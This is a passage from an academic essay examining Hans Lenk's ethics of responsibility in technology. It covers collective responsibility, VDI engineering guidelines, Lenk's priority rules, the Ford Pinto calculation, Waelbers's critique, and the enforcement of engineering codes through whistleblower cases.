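Payment is different again, because the total is fixed at 50 million euros. An equal split would be absurd, since even the cook would owe 50,000 euros. Lenk says a duty to compensate is easier to divide than moral responsibility, and he leaves most of the dividing to the law. The company would normally pay first and might then recover some of the money from people who were at fault. The size of someone's payment is therefore a poor measure of how badly they behaved.

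So the charge of vagueness is partly justified. Lenk can usually say what people have to do, at least when they know about a danger and can act on it. He is much less clear about how far each person is to blame for a joint result.

Lenk discusses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which resembles the easier version of the example. A rubber sealing ring failed in the cold, and seven astronauts died 73 seconds after take-off. The day before, engineers at the manufacturer Morton Thiokol had warned against launching. A senior engineer, Jerry Mason, told his colleague Robert Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund consented. Thousands of people had worked on the shuttle, but only a few knew about the warning and could still have insisted on a delay. Lenk asks whether everyone involved was responsible, or only NASA, or each to some degree, but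 he doesn't answer. By his own criteria, Mason and Lund were far more responsible than almost everyone else.

### Hermann Lübbe and the limits of power

Hermann Lübbe held that responsibility ends where the power to act ends, a principle that bears on people with little power. He thought scientists were "hopelessly overtaxed" by the demand that they answer for the harmful side effects of progress, and that solemn talk of responsibility compensates for practical helplessness. In his view, society as a whole has to decide these matters, and scientists take part as ordinary citizens with no special moral or political judgement. He accepted, however, that experts have to present the state of knowledge carefully and weigh the scientific arguments.

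He published this in a University of Bern series on science and responsibility. He was criticizing the general demand that scientists take responsibility for the effects of their work. In his 1981 lecture, Lenk contrasts him with the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that special knowledge or power brings special responsibility and wanted science students to make a promise modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Lenk replies that many people on both sides think too much about who caused a harm and too little about the duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

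This reply succeeds against someone who uses Lübbe's principle to excuse scientists altogether, but Lübbe didn't do that. It also doesn't refute the principle itself. By 1998 Lenk had come quite close to it, writing that nobody can be morally responsible for what they did not and could not know. For unforeseeable damage he relies on strict liability, under which a firm pays for the damage it caused even if it was not at fault.

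He also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Paul Thompson that reduces the gap. Thompson treats exposing others to a risk as an action in itself, for which people can be responsible even if they didn't want or expect the harm that followed. If a firm sells an aircraft with a doubtful cargo door, its managers may not know whether any aircraft will crash, but they know they are risking the passengers' lives. The proposal is compatible with Lübbe's principle, because the managers had the power not to take the risk, but it doesn't help with dangers that nobody suspected. Lenk is interested in it but says it would need workable rules for sharing out responsibility when many people impose a risk together.

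### Obermeier and "halved responsibility"

O.-P. Obermeier raised the opposite worry in 1979. He attacked a "theory of halved responsibility" that scientists could use as an all-purpose excuse to evade their responsibility to society. Lenk brings up the phrase to defend his own two-part account, in which people answer for what they have caused and also have a duty of care. He doesn't say whom Obermeier had in mind. Obermeier's article came out two years before the lecture, so it can't have been a reply to it.

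Lenk answers that he wants to widen responsibility, not halve it. He relieves researchers of strict responsibility for everything others do with their results, and gives them a duty of prevention shared with many other people. Whether this widens responsibility depends on how definite the new duty is. If nobody can say what it requires of a particular chemist, Lenk has replaced a clear duty with a vague one, and Obermeier has a point.

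Lenk's discussion of the physicist Werner Heisenberg makes the worry more concrete. Heisenberg thought that the person who takes the decisive step in a discovery bears no more responsibility for its consequences than everyone else who might have taken it. This again dilutes responsibility, but now among people who are only possible participants. Lenk insists that Heisenberg didn't mean it as an excuse. Heisenberg himself pointed out that Otto Hahn, whose experiments led to the discovery of nuclear fission, argued against its military use whenever he was asked. Hahn's conduct is a good example of what a duty of prevention can involve, but Heisenberg's principle doesn't explain why Hahn in particular had to speak up. Lenk's idea of a strategic position explains it better, because people listened to Hahn.

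Obermeier wanted a permanent commission to examine the ethical, social and legal consequences of biomedical research. Lenk thought that a commission covering all of basic research would be as overtaxed as the individual scientist, and that commissions work for narrow technical tasks, such as setting limits for air pollution. His objection is reasonable for a commission that tries to predict discoveries, but less convincing for one that reviews risky experiments already under way. Lenk himself allowed that ethics committees could make sense for medical experiments on people.

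### The exchange in *Ethik und Sozialwissenschaften*

Lenk and Maring put the problem of social traps up for debate in *Verantwortung und soziale Fallen* (1990). The business ethicist Karl Homann replied in *Kollektive Probleme und individualethisches Paradigma* (1990), whose title contrasts collective problems with an ethics made for individuals. In his work generally, Homann places morality mainly in the rules of the market, because a firm that behaves better than its competitors at its own expense may go bankrupt.

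That position is a serious challenge to co-responsibility in cumulative cases. If one of the fifty factory owners pays for filters, the trees still die and the owner's prices go up. Lenk and Maring concede much of this. In 1996 they wrote that mere appeals easily fizzle out, and Lenk called for legal sanctions and financial incentives. Co-responsibility can still require the owner to support a rule that would bind all fifty and to stop lobbying against one, which is a modest demand that a single owner can meet.

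Christoph Hubig, Weyma Lübbe and Otto Neumaier are also sometimes mentioned as critics of Lenk. The contents of *Ethik und Sozialwissenschaften* (1994) list their comments as responses to an article about risk and responsibility by Günter Ropohl, Lenk's co-editor, not to Lenk's work. Lenk and Maring also commented on the article, and asked in their title whether this was responsibility without a subject.

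### "System responsibility"

Lenk and Maring were more suspicious of a proposal to place responsibility in technical systems. The computer scientist Klaus Haefner wrote in 1984 that individuals could no longer bear responsibility for a complex information system or expert system (a program that gives specialist advice), because the responsibility was now in the systems. Bernd Beier, president of a society for medical computer law, asked for a separate "system responsibility" at a German parliamentary hearing. Lenk and Maring complained that he didn't explain what this meant. They accepted that insurers and lawyers can work out who pays for a computer error. But insurance doesn't bring anyone back to life, and they doubted that it makes people more careful.

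Lenk put it more bluntly in 1998, writing that a system "cannot bear responsibility". He feared that people would shirk their own by claiming that "the system did it". The later entry *Responsibility* says that the distribution of responsibility becomes more important in cases such as teams of programmers whose online tools other people use to make things together, but it still attributes that responsibility to people.

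This seems sensible, but it fits awkwardly with what Lenk and Maring say about companies. They hold that moral responsibility doesn't depend directly on biological or physical properties, and that a company needn't be a metaphysical person to have it. So they can't exclude a computer system merely because it isn't a human being. To distinguish the two, they need to say that a company acts through its members, who remain responsible alongside it, whereas Haefner wanted the system's responsibility to replace that of individuals. If an expert system in a hospital recommends a fatal dose, Lenk and Maring can hold the hospital responsible as an organisation, along with the doctor who should have checked the dose and the programmers who knew about the fault.

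## Engineering guidelines, technology assessment and the problem of enforcement

Lenk and Maring look to professional associations, companies, parliaments and courts to hold that hospital responsible in practice. Lenk worked for decades in one of these associations, the VDI (Association of German Engineers). It is much harder to show that he changed its rules than to document that he worked there.

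### What Lenk contributed to the VDI's rules

In *Technological Responsibility and the Humanities*, Lenk (1999) writes that he belonged to a VDI group on "humans and technology" with Günter Ropohl and two other Karlsruhe philosophers, Simon Moser and Ernst Oldemeyer. They "helped to write and promulgate" guidelines for technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's consequences before and during its use, though Lenk doesn't say which passages were his. After more than a dozen years of committee work, the VDI published guideline 3780 in 1991 and reissued it in German and English in 2000.

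The guideline is addressed to everyone who takes part in decisions about technology, including politicians and members of the public. It lists eight values: functioning, economic efficiency, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, the development of personality and the quality of society. It also describes how one value can serve another, as safety serves health, or compete with it, as when a heavier car protects its passengers better but burns more fuel.

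Lenk and Maring found the guideline useful as an introduction but too general for actual decisions. For example, recognising that safety competes with cost does not settle how planners should weigh them. They also remarked that the guideline does not mention their distinctions between types and levels of responsibility, and that it does not treat directly ethical questions at all. Three years later, Lenk wrote that it "defines and underscores" the responsibilities of engineers at all levels. This fits poorly with the earlier description, which is more believable because it is more detailed and gives Lenk less credit. So although Lenk helped with the guideline, it does not include the core of his theory.

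Lenk and Maring wanted the VDI to add a proper code of ethics with rules for conflicts. The VDI came closer to this with its *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* ("Ethical principles of the engineering profession"), published in 2002. Where values conflict, the principles require engineers to put human needs before any rights of nature itself, human rights before utility, the public good before private interests, and sufficient safety before function and profit. All four priorities have close counterparts in Lenk and Maring's rules.

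This is the best evidence that Lenk influenced German engineering rules, but it is not proof. Lenk and Maring had taken several of their priorities from an American business ethicist and a German technical standard, and the VDI could have used the same sources. In his chapter in Maring (2009), *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie*, Lenk welcomes the principles, which he dates to 2001, but does not claim to have drafted them. Maring had co-written an article on codes and law for a volume on engineers' responsibility that Christoph Hubig edited in 2000, so Lenk and Maring were at least close to the discussion.

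There is little testimony from other people about Lenk's influence. Grunwald called Lenk a pioneer, but Grunwald also worked in Karlsruhe and contributed to Maring's volume. Lenk and Maring report that the federal research ministry occasionally cited guideline 3780, which shows that officials knew the guideline but is little evidence of Lenk's own influence. His own university was slow to follow him. In 1999 only its civil engineers had to attend seminars in philosophy and social science, and ten years later Lenk could add only the electrical engineers. The German association of electrical engineers had earlier refused to adopt a translation of the code of its American counterpart, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

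### From one commission to many assessors

In 1981 Lenk doubted that a single ethics commission could oversee all of basic research. By 1996 he and Maring wanted assessment to continue from a technology's planning until the product goes out of service. They wanted companies, state funding agencies, universities, engineering associations and courts to share this work.

This is mostly a change of emphasis, although it looks like a change of mind. In 2009 Lenk recalled that he had already proposed ombudsmen and ethics committees for engineering associations in 1981. He objected then to giving one body an impossible task. Giving many bodies smaller tasks avoids that problem, but it also allows each body to assume that another is dealing with a danger.

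Ropohl's scheme, which Lenk and Maring adopt, is meant to settle which of three levels should act on a problem: the individual engineer, the company or the state. A problem stays at the lowest level that can deal with it. If an engineer finds that a pump leaks and can redesign it, nobody else needs to act. If the redesign requires money or a later delivery date, the company has to decide. If no company can afford the better pump while its competitors sell the cheap one, the state should set a standard for all of them.

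The scheme works well for the pump because everyone can see what the solution is. Other cases are harder. In Maring's volume, Ropohl himself describes engineers who build a diesel engine without knowing whether the buyer will put it into a bulldozer or a vehicle that launches missiles, so they can't assess its use. He also asks how science and politics could steer a process when more than three quarters of it takes place in industry. The state is supposed to help when companies fail, but it often depends on those companies for the information that would show they have failed.

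Lenk and Maring propose a kind of round table where politicians, scientists, engineers and managers work together. They compare it to West Germany's "concerted action", in which the government coordinated economic policy with employers and unions. They insist that the talks must have consequences, but they don't say what happens if a company takes part and then ignores the result. The German parliament has had its own technology assessment office since 1990, which also only advises.

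### The priority rules

Assessors also need to know what should prevail when values conflict. Lenk and Maring developed their priority rules for this purpose. Ten of them appear in Lenk and Maring, *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology*, a report on a project that collected about 280 codes of ethics and similar texts, mostly American. Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, have 15 rules, and Lenk's 2009 chapter has 20. They adapted the first four from the business ethicist Patricia Werhane. The main priorities in the 2002 version are:

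- A person's basic rights come before any weighing of benefits.
- Avoiding harm comes before increasing benefits.
- "Universal moral responsibility generally takes preference over role and task responsibility."
- The common good comes before particular interests.
- "Safety comes before technical-functional and economic considerations."
- Urgent ecological needs come before economic utility.
- Human and social needs come before the protection of nature and species, although people should look for a compromise.

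The rules hold only *prima facie*, which means that a stronger moral duty can override them. They are clear in the case of the engineer whose client wants a smaller, cheaper spillway for the dam. She must not sign if it would endanger the people downstream, whatever her contract requires.

The rules help less with the dam that threatened a rare fish. If the electricity from the dam counts as an economic benefit, an urgent need to protect the river comes first. If it counts as a social need of the town, that need comes before the fish. The dispute is then about how to classify the electricity, and the rules don't settle that.

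The last rule in the 2002 list causes a different difficulty. It puts "concrete humanity", meaning humane treatment of the people in a particular situation, before abstract requirements and universal principles. Lenk later called it at most a rule about the other rules. It guards against applying the list mechanically, but it also lets people set the list aside. If an engineer stays silent about a defect because losing her job would ruin her family, both she and the people her silence endangers could appeal to concrete humanity.

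Lenk kept revising the list. One rule in the 2002 version is to choose the solution that causes the least damage "or maximises" utility, even though the next rule postpones considering utility. The 2009 version drops the phrase, which removes the contradiction. Lenk was still stressing the importance of priority rules at a conference in 2019, according to the preface to Mieg, Lenk and Parthey (2020), *Wissenschaftsverantwortung*.

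### The Ford calculation

The rules seem easy to apply to the Ford Pinto calculation, which compared benefits of 49.5 million dollars with costs of 137 million. The lower figure comes from valuing each death at 200,000 dollars, each injury at 67,000 and each burnt car at 700. Lenk and Maring object that the calculation leaves out people's rights to life and health, which should come before any comparison of costs and benefits.

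But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz explained in 1991 that Ford had written the document for the American road safety agency, not to decide how to build the Pinto. The agency was considering a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The calculation covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by the whole industry, and the value of 200,000 dollars per death came from the agency. It did not cover fires after collisions from behind, for which the Pinto became notorious.

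Lenk's 2009 retelling adds further errors. He reports about 9,000 deaths in four years and almost 20 million cars delivered by 1977. Ford built only about three million Pintos. The agency counted 27 deaths in fires after rear collisions, and the magazine *Mother Jones*, which made the scandal famous, estimated 500 to 900. The car did have a dangerous fuel tank, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million vehicles in 1978. The case against the Pinto therefore has to rest on how Ford designed and tested the car.

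The real document is a better test of the priority rules, because a safety agency has to weigh safety against cost all the time. If the right to life always came before cost, the agency would have to require every part that might save a life, and hardly anyone could afford a car. Lenk can't want this, since he defended motor traffic against Spaemann's stricter standard in 1981.

Lenk and Maring hint at a solution when they distinguish a fundamentally defective product from one that is merely less safe than it could be. A company must not sell the defective product, but it may weigh costs when it chooses among acceptable degrees of safety. This is sensible, and it fits DIN 31000, the German technical standard they cite. Under that standard, engineers should choose the most economical solution that meets the safety goal and give safety priority in cases of doubt, but somebody still has to decide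 what the safety goal is.

One can also criticise the calculation on its own terms. If the agency had valued each death at about 690,000 dollars, with everything else unchanged, the part would have paid for itself. The result depended heavily on a number that people had chosen. A regulator can dispute that number without rejecting cost-benefit analysis.

### Waelbers and the charge that rules age

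In 2009 the philosopher Katinka Waelbers objected more generally that "static" rules such as Lenk's can't keep up with technology, because technology changes both what people do and what they consider right.

In her example, residents of a wealthy neighbourhood complain about traffic, and the city council asks a civil servant to solve the problem. He has barriers built throughout the neighbourhood and promises to review them after a year. The review shows that many drivers, instead of using the congested main road, now take a detour through a poorer area where many young families live. Accidents there have increased, and children playing in the street have died. Waelbers asks whether the drivers, the civil servant, the council or even the parents are to blame. In her view, nobody could have foreseen the result.

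She identifies four conditions that traditional theories set for blaming someone, and argues that technology undermines each of them:

- **The person acted themselves.** Many people develop and use a technology, and the devices also shape the outcome. Waelbers mentions a German castle whose builders made the stairs uneven to slow down attackers. Tourists now stumble on them.
- **The person acted freely.** Earlier technology limits later choices. Manufacturers keep the inefficient QWERTY keyboard because typists and software have adapted to it.
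- **The person knew the relevant facts, or could have known them.** Builders used asbestos against fire for decades before people realised that it caused cancer.
- **The person knew the relevant moral norms, or could have known them.** Technology can change the norms. If cheap genetic screening for intelligence became normal, parents who now find it wrong might come to think they had a duty to use it.

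Waelbers relies here on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that devices alter people's aims as well as helping to achieve them. He called a speed bump a "sleeping policeman". It slows drivers when no officer is present and long after the planners have left. Waelbers concludes that responsibility should concern the effort people make to think about their social role. They should imagine how others will use a device and consider the values of those it will affect. This applies to users, managers and politicians as well as to engineers.

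Her account of Lenk is partly inaccurate. She presents action responsibility and universal moral responsibility as two theories of when to blame someone, one concerned with causes and intentions and the other with obedience to moral rules. For Lenk they are levels that can apply to the same act, and the second concerns people's well-being, not obedience. She also leaves out the duty to prevent harm in Lenk's theory, which is forward-looking like her own proposal. She is right that he doesn't regard the duties of a job as moral in themselves, but he and Maring count following a professional code of ethics as a moral duty.

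Calling Lenk's approach "static" is also unfair. Lenk wrote in 1999 that even if a "basic core of ethical principles" remains, applying it to new conditions requires further development. He and Maring revised their own list, and the later additions include rules about future generations. But they give no procedure for revising the rules. They don't say who should check them, how often, or what would show that one has become outdated.

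The objection also affects some rules more than others. "Safety first" was as sound when builders started using asbestos as it is now, and only their knowledge of the danger has changed. Genetic screening is a harder case for Lenk, because people might disagree about whether a screened child has gained an advantage or an unscreened child has suffered a harm. Until they agree on that, they can't apply a rule that ranks avoiding harm above increasing benefits.

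Waelbers's traffic case supports Lenk to some extent. Lenk's rules require compromises that consider everyone's interests equally, and following them would have drawn the council's attention to the poorer area. The detours were also probably foreseeable, since drivers commonly look for another way when a road closes. Waelbers asks whether the civil servant researched how drivers would behave, a question that makes sense only if research could have warned him. The planned review resembles the continuous assessment that Lenk and Maring want, though a year was a long time to wait.

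She admits that her proposal leaves open how much effort people owe and whether they should sacrifice their careers when someone else would do the job anyway. Lenk's rules leave the same questions open, because engineers may know exactly what they ought to do and still lose their jobs for doing it.

### Who would enforce the rules?

Lenk and Maring concede that appeals alone achieve little. In their project report, they add that codes of ethics create a social trap of their own, because a firm that obeys the code bears the costs while a competitor that secretly breaks it gains an advantage. They therefore propose public shaming, support from professional bodies and legal backing.

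Consumers and journalists would do the shaming. Lenk and Maring take the idea from the philosopher Peter French, who named it after Hester Prynne, who is punished in *The Scarlet Letter* by having to wear a mark of disgrace. Their example is the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell wanted to sink in the Atlantic. After protests and a consumer boycott in 1995, the company gave up the plan. The case shows that shaming can change a company's decision, but not that the public picks the right targets. Greenpeace, which led the campaign, later apologised for greatly overestimating how much oil was on board. Shaming also works best against companies that sell directly to the public, since few people could boycott the maker of a defective valve. Lenk says that the IEEE's published lists of "unethical" companies worked, but he gives no example of a company that changed its behaviour because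 of them.

Professional associations know more about the technology, but they have limited power. Lenk describes three engineers at BART, the railway system around San Francisco, who warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. Managers dismissed their warnings, so the engineers went to the board. A board member told the press, and the company fired them. A train later had an accident when the safety system failed, and independent studies confirmed their criticism. The IEEE supported the engineers in court, but they settled because they needed money. Six years later, the IEEE gave each of them a certificate and 750 dollars. In another case, the association persuaded a manufacturer to correct a dangerous medical prosthesis.

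Lenk also found that many cases before the ethics committee of an American engineering society concerned advertising and unfair competition between engineers, not danger to the public. In his volume with colleagues, the sociologist of science Harald Mieg thinks that professional self-regulation works better in universities than in industrial laboratories. If he is right, it works less well for most engineers, who work in industry.

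German engineers had even less support. When Ropohl asked readers of the VDI's newspaper to report ethical violations anonymously, he received nine cases. Some people concluded that all was well, but fear of dismissal could equally explain the low number. In one case, an electronics specialist questioned the safety instruments of the Kalkar nuclear reactor. His employer fired him and threatened him with a penalty of half a million marks if he continued. A court upheld his right to call the reactor dangerous, but apparently nobody changed the instruments.

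Ropohl's other example in Maring's volume is an engineer who had helped to build Berlin's Congress Hall and repeatedly warned his company that it needed repair. The company told him to keep quiet, and he eventually took early retirement. Part of the roof then collapsed, killing one person. He had not gone public, out of loyalty to the company and his profession, and there was no neutral body he could approach in confidence. Ropohl wrote in 2009 that there still wasn't one.

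The law can impose heavier penalties and protect people who speak up. Lenk mentions a 1999 case in which a Californian court ordered General Motors to pay 4.9 billion dollars after a rear collision caused a fire. The court later reduced the sum considerably, but damages on that scale change a company's calculations in a way that a code of ethics can't. Lenk and Maring also hope that judges will use professional codes to interpret general legal terms such as "good morals", but they don't cite a judgment that did so.

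German labour law gives limited protection to employees who refuse work on grounds of conscience. Ropohl describes doctors who refused to test a drug against radiation sickness because an army might use it in a nuclear war. Their employer dismissed them, but the Federal Labour Court recognised their right to refuse. Even so, employees in this position keep their jobs only if the employer can give them other work. Refusal also achieves little when a colleague takes over the project. It would not have helped the engineer in Berlin, because his company was doing too little and had not asked him to do anything he could refuse.

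Since July 2023, a German law has protected employees who report certain legal violations and has provided official offices outside the company to receive their reports. The law fills much of the gap Ropohl described, although it came from an EU directive, not from the VDI or Lenk's rules. It mainly covers breaches of existing law, so an engineer who thinks a lawful design is dangerous may still have to rely on her employer, her association or the press.
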